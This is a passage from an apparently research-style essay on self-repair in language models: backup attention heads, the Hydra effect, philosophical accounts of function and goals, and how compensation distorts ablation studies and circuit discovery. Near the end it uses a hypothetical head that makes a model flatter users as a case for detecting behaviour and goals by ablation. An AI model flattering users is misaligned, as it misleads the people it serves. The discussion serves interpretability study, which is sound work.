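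A prompt plays a similar part in a language model. Llama can return to the question in the prompt, and a later head can attend to "Mary" there no matter which earlier heads are missing. This helps explain how recovery is possible, but it doesn't show that recovery is the goal, since a head that copies the wrong name draws on the same prompt.

### What a part is for

A component could have the function of compensating without having a goal. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that goals belong to activities and processes, while any biological trait may have a function. For example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

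According to a theory that goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped animals survive. The thumping sound didn't help, so it isn't a function. By the same reasoning, compensating is a function of a trained network's backup heads only if they formed because training rewarded compensation.

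The response we can measure may also differ from the effect that selection favoured. Wright's example, which Okasha discusses, is plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be the goal. The benefit that selection favoured is probably something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. (Wright thought it was a steady supply of oxygen.) Head 10.7 may be a similar case. It responds to predicted words that already appear in the text, while training probably favoured it for improving predictions overall. On IOI sentences, it still responds to these words, but this doesn't improve the prediction.

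Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the idea that functions explain why natural parts exist. He imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic in a ruined building and that local people have used for centuries to tell the time. The stone works as a sundial, but that isn't why it is there. For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The function is relative to an explanation of that capacity, which must be correct and must cite the part's ability to make that contribution.

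His account works well for redundant parts. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, even though the right kidney could normally manage alone. Similarly, when we explain how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, head 10.10 has the function of copying names, even while the name movers do most of the copying. When we explain how the model withstands the loss of the name movers, the head's function is to make up for part of that loss. Neither function implies a goal or any particular history.

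Cummins also explains why some functions are hardly worth mentioning. The heart adds to the overall noise of the circulatory system, but we learn little by adding up the noises of the parts. Functional explanations are more useful when simple parts are organised to produce a capacity quite unlike their own. The IOI circuit is a good example, but normalisation's share of self-repair is not, because a single division accounts for all of it.

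### When a goal improves prediction

Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not depend on a thing's history or mechanism. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do: use physics, assume it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. In his view, anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way.

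Dennett's second strategy, predicting what a thing will do from its design, can fail under conditions the design didn't allow for. We can predict an alarm clock this way, but if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. Rushing and Nanda raised a similar worry about ablation when they suggested that much self-repair might result from putting a network into states that training had not prepared it for.

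Dennett applies the intentional stance very widely. He says a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough, and even describes lightning as wanting the best way to the ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter approach, using the example of an animal that finds food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Physiology would probably reveal nothing that these behaviours share and others lack, so saying that their goal is to get food adds information. Attributing a goal to a simple thermostat adds nothing, because it does only one kind of thing, by one mechanism.

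Normalisation has no goal by this stricter standard. A formula gives its effect exactly, while assuming that normalisation protects the right answer leads to false predictions whenever a wrong token is ahead. A straight line defined by two numbers predicts most of what the counterweights do.

Qwen's repair is at the other extreme. Nobody could have predicted its edits from the weights, but anyone who knew its instructions would have expected it to look for the fault, test its changes and undo those that made things worse. The edits had little in common apart from their aim. Its main error also makes sense under the intentional stance, since altering 19 undamaged matrices was reasonable for an agent that believed the damage was widespread. Llama falls in between, because the goal of answering the question explains what it does when it restarts but not why it restarts so rarely.

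A model's answer often survives the loss of a head, but an outcome can be stable without anything working to keep it stable. Self-repair might still seem to be what the intentional stance is meant to capture, because in a later passage of the essay, quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes of patterns in human affairs "absorbing physical perturbations" and surviving them.

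Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate the difficulty with a mouse looking for cheese. One proposed measure of goal-directedness compares the mouse's moves with those of an animal doing its best to reach the cheese. If the cheese is replaced with a black hole that the mouse will fall into wherever it goes, wandering at random is as good as any plan for reaching it, so arriving there shows nothing about the mouse's goals. Similarly, GPT-2 small keeps about half of its IOI margin without the name movers and the backup heads, so the fact that "Mary" still comes out ahead is weak evidence that the backup heads are aiming at "Mary".

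They also ask how precisely anyone can specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. A backup head's supposed goal is just as unclear. It might be to raise the logit of "Mary", to preserve the model's original prediction or to name the person who receives the drink. On ordinary IOI sentences, all three goals usually call for the same output.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure shows only how well some model of an agent fits the system. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and they infer from this that networks do not encode goals directly. That inference goes too far, because many different sets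 of weights can compute the same function. A classifier may therefore miss a goal in the raw weights that would be obvious from the network's activations or its responses to interventions. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limitations of their classifiers may explain the result.

Their more general doubt is reasonable, and Okasha shares some of it. He observes that Nagel and his opponent, the biologist Ernst Mayr, both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their theories against those judgements. Nobody has reliable judgements of this kind about attention heads.

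### The cases compared

We can avoid some of this disagreement by asking narrower questions about each case. The questions in the table are whether the response depends on an error in the answer, whether its direction would change if a different answer were right, whether the model can reach the same result by several routes, and whether training selected the response because it compensates.

| Case | Depends on an error in the answer? | Changes direction with the right answer? | Several routes? | Selected to compensate? |
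|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | No, on the stream's size | No | No | No |
| Head 10.7 (copy suppression) | No, mainly on predicted words | No, it can lower right and wrong words | No | Probably not |
| Backup heads | Not shown | Tested only in part | Yes, other heads also respond | Unclear |
| Hydra effect | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, attention and MLP layers respond | Unclear |
| Erasing neurons | Not shown | Not tested | Different neurons on different text | Probably not |
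| Neuron L38.n7088 in Gemma | No, mainly on the core's signal | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama's restarts | Probably, since off-topic text can trigger them | Not tested on identical text | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen's repair | Yes, on test results | Not tested | Yes, it tried several edits | Not tested |

The case for calling self-repair goal-directed is strongest for Qwen's repair, weaker for Llama's restarts, and almost nonexistent for normalisation. The main dispute is over the backup heads and the attention half of the Hydra effect.

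One argument against calling self-repair goal-directed is that much of it has no connection with the right answer. Normalisation and copy suppression can both help preserve a wrong answer, and head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right name even in the intact model. Repair is also incomplete and varies greatly from token to token.

Incomplete repair is weaker evidence against a goal than it looks, because real controllers also leave part of an error uncorrected. Suppose an open window would cool a room by 6 degrees, and the heating adds 2 degrees of warmth for every degree the room is below its set temperature. The room settles 2 degrees below that temperature, because a shortfall of 2 degrees produces 4 degrees of extra warmth. The heating has restored two thirds of the loss, much like the middle layers in the Hydra experiment. It can't restore all of it, because it adds extra heat only while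 the room is too cold. The variation between tokens is harder to explain this way, although a badly adjusted controller would also be erratic.

People who think the compensation is goal-directed can also point to how specific the backup heads are. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the outputs of matched random heads became only 0.6% longer, and removing other sets of heads did not bring out the same backups. A general side effect of damage, like the one normalisation produces, should not be so selective.

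The same result counts against the view that the backup heads protect the answer. Removing the other sets reduced the margin by a similar amount, so a component that responded to the loss of margin should have responded then too. The backup heads seem to respond to something more specific, perhaps the sign of an unfinished task that Rushing and Nanda proposed. If that counts as a goal, the goal is only to get a name copied, much as the kidneys regulate water rather than the animal's overall health.

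Later layers also read a running estimate of the answer. Head 10.7, for example, responds to the words the model is already predicting. An error-correcting system needs to read such an estimate and compare it with a standard, but nobody has shown that later layers make this comparison.

### An experiment to tell the readings apart

To look for such a standard, researchers could change the right answer while keeping the upstream signal the same. In the IOI task, "Mary" is right if John gives the drink, and "John" is right if Mary does. In both sentences, they would overwrite the name movers' outputs with the same vectors, first ones that favour "Mary" and then ones that favour "John". They would then measure how far each later head pushes the model towards "Mary" and away from "John".

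Let c be +1 if "Mary" is right and −1 if "John" is right, and let s be +1 if the name movers favour "Mary" and −1 if they favour "John". If the head's response is linear, its push towards "Mary" is

R = a·c − k·s.

Here a measures how strongly the head follows the right answer, and k measures how strongly it opposes the name movers. A pure counterweight has a = 0. A head that corrects errors has a = k, so R = k(c − s), which is zero whenever the name movers are right. The table uses a strength of 0.5 throughout and includes a third kind of head, which supports the right name and ignores the name movers (k = 0).

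| Name movers favour | Right answer | Pure counterweight | Error-correcting head | Head with constant support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Mary | John | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| John | Mary | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| John | John | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

An ordinary ablation of the name movers, with the right answer fixed, could not tell the first two kinds apart, because setting s to zero when "Mary" is right raises the push by 0.5 in both.

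The true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues come close to this test, because reversing the signal gives the core the same value on a false statement as it normally has on the true partner. We can therefore regroup their figures for neuron L38.n7088 by the core's value. When the core had the value it normally takes on a true statement, the neuron favoured "false" by 1.42 if the statement was in fact true and by 0.61 if it was false. When the core had the value it normally takes on a false statement, the neuron favoured "true" by 0.47 if the statement was true and by 0.72 if it was false.

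The neuron pushed against the core in all four situations, and it pushed harder when the core was right. An error-correcting neuron would push harder when the core was wrong. In the formula, a is the paper's "own" value and k is the slope with its sign reversed. This neuron's a is negative, whereas an error-corrector's would equal k. The direction in Mistral's layer 22 that always supports the right verdict has an a nearly four times its k, so its support is mostly constant. Neither looks like an error-corrector, though these are only two of the directions the researchers measured.

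The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues report can't show whether the backup heads are goal-directed, since a counterweight and an error-corrector may have the same slope. The experiment would also need a condition that removes the name movers' outputs, because some backup heads hardly respond when the two names are exchanged. Existing ablations suggest that the backup heads as a group would then favour whichever name was right, as they did across many sentences with different names. But a head that does the same job as the name movers would also favour the right name, without checking their outputs.

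If a head did pass the test, researchers could then investigate where its standard comes from. The S-inhibition heads send later heads a signal marking which name to avoid, and researchers could reverse that signal while leaving the sentence unchanged. A head that followed the reversed signal would be aiming at whichever name the signal favors, which is normally the correct one. It could still count as goal-directed, since a thermostat also follows its dial rather than the comfort of the people in the room.

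A failure would be harder to interpret. Tugby describes a cat waiting to catch a mouse. When the mouse appears, the cat's owner immediately offers it salmon, so it never gives chase, although catching the mouse was its goal. Overwriting a head's output might likewise disable the response that researchers want to observe. Steering seems to have had a similar effect on Llama's restarts. Using signals within the range found on real sentences would reduce this risk.

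A final check would weaken the right name in another way, such as by subtracting part of the vector for "Mary" from the residual stream before the backup heads read it, while leaving the name movers alone. A head that protects the answer should respond to this loss as it does to the loss of the name movers. *Copy Suppression* reports that removing the "Mary" part of earlier heads' outputs from the backup heads' input hardly changed what most of them contributed, which gives some reason to expect that most would not respond this way.

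## What self-repair does to conclusions drawn from ablation

Self-repair distorts the results of ablation experiments, whether or not it has a purpose. Ablating an important component can have little effect because a backup compensates, so the component looks unimportant. The backup looks unimportant too, because ablating it alone also does little. A circuit that researchers assemble from such results may reproduce the intact model's answers but fail to predict what happens when part of the model is ablated.

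### When either component is enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer (a score of 1) if at least one of two components, A and B, is working, and a wrong answer (a score of 0) if neither is. Ablating either component alone leaves the score at 1, because the other is enough. Ablating both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model needs at least one of them to give the right answer.

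One way to divide credit between the components is to remove them one after the other and average each one's effect over the possible orders. If A is removed first, removing it has an effect of 0, and removing B then has an effect of 1. If B is removed first, the effects are swapped. Each component's average effect is therefore 0.5, which game theorists call its Shapley value.

The two values add up to the right total, but they don't show how the components work together. The table compares three arrangements. In the first column, both components write the answer. In the second, B writes it only if A has not. In the third, neither component has any effect alone. The two "restoring" rows give the results of running the model on a different prompt, which contains no clue to the answer, and inserting one component's output from the original prompt.

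| Test | Either is enough | B is a dormant backup | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from ablating A while B keeps its original output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from restoring only B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss over both orders | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

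The averages are identical in all three columns. A researcher can use single ablations to identify the case where both components are needed, but not to distinguish a dormant backup from an equal partner. That requires holding B at its original output or restoring it alone.

### What "responsible" can mean

Edin and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to illustrate cases where either of two parts is enough to produce a result. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have killed him, which philosophers call overdetermination. The prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes neither look responsible.

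A dormant backup corresponds to a different puzzle, called preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so a simple test of what would have happened otherwise suggests that her throw didn't break it.

Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation solves this by holding some other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was the cause. Researchers do the same when they ablate a head and hold its backup at its original output. The method doesn't help with the firing squad, because the other soldier's actual shot was enough to kill the prisoner. In the later version of Halpern's definition, the cause is the two shots together, and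 each is part of it.

Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the thing in question. Each soldier gets 0.5, because the other would have to hold fire first. Suzy gets 1 and Billy gets 0. If two components are both needed, each gets 1. Unlike the average over orders, this measure gives a different result for each column of the table.

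Calling a component "responsible" for an answer may therefore mean that it produced the answer on this occasion, that the model could not have answered without it, or that it could produce the answer if other components failed. An ordinary ablation tests only whether the model can answer without the component. The same kind of test would miss Suzy's throw, which broke the bottle, because the bottle would have broken without it.

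### The same errors in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured these errors for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of an ordinary IOI sentence and one with three unrelated names. They tested every head in two ways. Noising runs the model on the ordinary sentence and inserts the head's output from the altered one, so it is a form of resample ablation. Denoising runs the altered sentence and inserts the head's output from the ordinary one. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

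noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

When either of two components is enough on its own, this equation becomes 0 = 1 + (−1). For name mover 9.9, it was 0.294 = 2.575 + (−2.281). That head ranked first of the 144 by denoising but twelfth by noising. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

Ablating the name movers changed the effect of three of these four heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by at most 0.02 logits. The effect of head 10.2, which copies both names, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2, which mainly copies the wrong name, went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Ahmad and colleagues also found that, of the original backups, heads 10.2 and 11.2 had the steepest slopes. In both studies, then, the heads that looked most like substitutes for the name movers hardly responded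 when the name movers changed.

The error also occurs with whole circuits. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by about 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so predicting their effect in the damaged model from their effect in the intact one would give the wrong sign.

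### Getting more from a single ablation

The easiest remedy is to report a component's direct effect alongside its total effect. A large gap between the two, like the one Gong and colleagues found for the name movers, shows that something compensated. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the ratio of direct to total effect as a sign of such cancellation. In Pythia-12B, the median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect. Of three neurons they examined whose importance a standard method had badly underestimated, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2.

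The third neuron had no direct effect at all, so the ratio gave no warning. It also doesn't identify which components compensated.

Another remedy is to avoid zero ablation, which tends to shrink the residual stream, or to hold the normalisation factor fixed. Either change removes one source of self-repair but leaves backup heads and copy suppression in place. The choice of replacement also affects what the experiment measures. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing a set of components with denoising the same set. It found a clear gap between the two effects in all five cases, and treats zeroing and denoising as different operations rather than as two estimates of one quantity.

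Freezing later components addresses the problem more directly, because frozen components can't compensate for an ablation. When Gong and colleagues froze the backup heads, removing the name movers did more damage. Researchers can also freeze only part of what a later head does. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed three previous-token heads from a small transformer. Accuracy was 99.85% when the later heads kept their original attention patterns, and 69.87% when the removal could affect only those patterns. The three heads evidently mattered because they guided where later heads attended.

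But freezing later components keeps an ablation from disrupting them as well as keeping them from compensating. If a researcher freezes everything after a component, the ablation measures only that component's direct effect, so heads that work entirely through other heads, like the duplicate-token heads, look useless. Freezing also reveals nothing when both components were already supplying the answer, as in the first column of the table.

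### Removing several components together

Joint ablation reveals both components that share work equally and backups that stay dormant until other components are ablated. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compared joint ablation with the sum of separate ablations on IOI. Ablating the name movers lowered the right name's margin over the wrong one by 0.463, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.350, a total of 0.813. Ablating both groups together lowered it by 1.869. From a starting margin of 1.5, the summed effects would leave the right name ahead by 0.69, but the joint effect would put it behind by 0.37.

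The largest interaction, however, was between the name movers and the two negative heads. Averaged over eight kinds of prompt, ablating the name movers lowered the margin by 0.30 and ablating the negative heads raised it by 2.27. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would have raised the margin by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. With the name movers no longer copying the name, the negative heads had little left to suppress, so removing them barely raised the margin.

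Erramilli also tested how well such effects predict the result of removing other combinations of heads. A model that added the groups' effects explained 75% of the variation. Allowing the name movers and backups to interact raised this to 77%, while allowing the name movers and negative heads to interact raised it to 89%. So on this task, the backups are not the main reason why the effects of separate ablations fail to predict the effects of joint ones.

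Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a more extreme case in ten small transformers that he trained to sort numbers. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant when he ablated them one at a time, which reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points each. Ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. The paper describes this as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but it divides the joint loss by the average loss for a single component rather than by the sum of the separate losses. For two components, that sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio would be about 7. For four, the ratio would be about 3.5. The results also varied widely between models. In one, the joint ablation reduced accuracy from 73% to zero, although the single ablations had done no harm on average. In another, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint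 loss was 14, which is no more than the separate losses would add up to.

The drawback of joint ablation is the number of possible sets. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. CoAx needs far fewer runs, but the user has to know the primary set beforehand. Other shortcuts rest on assumptions about how components combine. *MinShap* (2026), a method based on Shapley values, assumes that if a component adds nothing to a small group of working components, it will add nothing to a larger group. According to the paper, strong redundancy, or a network that reorganises itself under ablation, could violate this assumption. Two components that are both needed would also violate it, since each adds nothing until the other is present.

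### Combining noising with denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for either-or structure without trying every combination. They run a circuit search once with noising and once with denoising, then sort the connections between components by which search finds them. Connections that only noising finds are "AND" connections, where several inputs are all needed. Those that only denoising finds are "OR" connections, where any one input is enough. Connections that both searches find are "ADDER" connections, whose effects add up.

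A search that uses only noising tends to keep one side of an either-or pair. It discards whichever side it tests first, because the other is enough, and then keeps the other because the first is gone, so the circuit depends partly on chance. Chen and colleagues ran three standard search methods on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds each and counted how many connections differed between seeds in IOI circuits of 1,000 connections. Noising alone gave about 90 more differing connections than the combined search in one method, 22 more in another and 5 more in the third.

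The figure of 90 may overstate the benefit of denoising, because the researchers combined the searches for that method by averaging two separately trained sets of scores. Averaging tends to reduce random variation whatever the scores measure.

Denoising also misses dormant backups, because it inserts the output a component had in the intact model, where a dormant backup produces nothing useful. Head 10.2 is a partial example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of only −0.07 for it, yet its effect grew about sixfold when they ablated the name movers.

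The sign of an interaction does not identify what a head does either. Duplicate-token heads help to find the right name and negative name movers suppress it, yet both have positive interactions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measured interactions between pairs of ten IOI heads. Pairs that cooperate score positive, and pairs that duplicate each other's work score negative. Induction head 5.5 was in both the most negative and the most positive pair. It scored −0.226 with duplicate-token head 3.0, which also signals the position of the first "John", and +0.193 with S-inhibition head 7.3, which passes that information on. A single importance score for head 5.5 cannot represent both relationships.

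### Correcting gradient-based estimates

Testing every component separately takes a long time in a large model, so many circuit searches estimate each component's effect from gradients. A gradient shows how the model's output would change if a component's output changed very slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

Self-repair makes gradient-based estimates of an ablation's total effect sensitive to error. Suppose ablating a head directly lowers a logit by 1.00 and later components restore 0.80, so the true total effect is −0.20. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by a fifth, at 0.96, the estimated total effect is −0.04, only a fifth of the true effect.

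Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time and averaging the sizes of the estimates. If one layer's response was cancelling a head's direct effect, blocking that layer makes the head's importance visible again. But the estimates are still meant to approximate single ablations, which have the same weakness.

Gong and colleagues used this correction to look for the eight backup heads, and it raised the AUC only from 0.650 to 0.665. A gradient-based score that compared the model before and after the name movers were removed reached 0.938, nearly as high as CoAx.

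Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. It makes attention weights more even, so the gradient better approximates the effect of suppressing several attention scores together. It treats the normalisation factor as fixed, and it corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On a benchmark that scores circuits by how well they preserve a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the best older method tested on every task.

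The correction for attention self-repair seems to contribute little to this improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and ran a related test, which measures how well a method identifies the words that matter to an answer. For Llama-3.2-1B on one set of questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the attention correction and to 0.36 without the fixed normalisation. On some other tests, removing the attention correction improved the score. The correction assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together, an assumption the researchers call naive.

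### Does this change the main findings?

Researchers could reply that these errors rarely hide the main parts of a circuit. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is usually partial, so ablating an important head still tends to have some effect. A few components also contribute far more than the rest, and these can lose much of their measured effect and still stand out. In the comparison by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, name mover 9.9 lost nearly nine tenths of its effect but still ranked twelfth, which would put it in a 26-head circuit.

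Other results support this reply. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching each connection separately scored 2.30 on the benchmark that Edin and colleagues used, slightly better than GIM's 2.24, even though researchers discovered backup heads on this task. Chen and colleagues accept that including both sides of either-or pairs made their circuits little better at reproducing the intact model. Erramilli found that adding effects together predicted 98% of the variation in how new interventions changed Qwen-2.5-7B's tendency to refuse requests, and that including interactions between pairs brought no measurable improvement.

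The reply is reasonable when the aim is to find large contributors in an intact model, but even then, partial repair preserves the ranking of components only if it is similar for all of them. If later layers restored 70% of every head's contribution, all the measured effects would shrink but their order would stay the same. But self-repair varies widely, even between heads in the same layer.

The amount of distortion also depends on the prompts and the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the correlation between the rankings from noising and denoising, where 1 means identical orders. On a grammar task whose paired sentences differed in one word, the correlation was 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15. On IOI in Qwen-2.5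 0.5B, patching each connection separately scored 1.21, much worse than GIM's 2.02.

The rankings can agree closely and still miss important heads. All four induction heads ranked outside the top 26 when noising used sentences with the names swapped. Those sentences still have a repeated name in the same place, so the swap changes little for heads that detect repetition.

Some of the models researchers use to check their methods make the problem look smaller than it is. One common benchmark contains transformers whose circuits are known because a program called Tracr builds them from written code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of the 129 programs they tested. A circuit search could therefore succeed on most of these programs and still fail in a trained model with backups.

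The reply does not work at all for claims that a component does nothing, that a circuit is complete, or that deleting certain parts will have a predictable effect. These claims depend on what happens in a damaged model, and the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit show how much that can differ from what happens in an intact one.

### Claims that a component carries a behaviour or a goal

Suppose researchers suspect that a particular head makes a model flatter its users. If they ablate the head and the model flatters as much as before, this doesn't refute their claim. The head may have been producing the flattery until another head compensated for its loss, several heads may each have been enough to produce it, or the head may have had no role in it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers could hold later components at their original outputs, look for heads whose effect grows after the ablation,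 and then remove those heads together with the first. They could also insert the suspected head's output into a run without flattery and see whether flattery appears.

The result also doesn't show that the network acts to preserve the flattery. If either of two heads was enough to produce it, the remaining one may be doing exactly what it did before. Or a later head that had been suppressing flattering words may have had less to suppress. If the researchers think the head carries a goal, such as winning the user's approval, they would need more evidence to show that the network acts to preserve that goal. They would need to see the response change when something different would win approval.

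If ablating the head removed the flattery, the head might produce the flattery itself, or it might only supply information that other heads need to produce it. For example, the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small matter a good deal when the rest of the circuit is working, but restoring one alone does almost nothing to bring back the right name.
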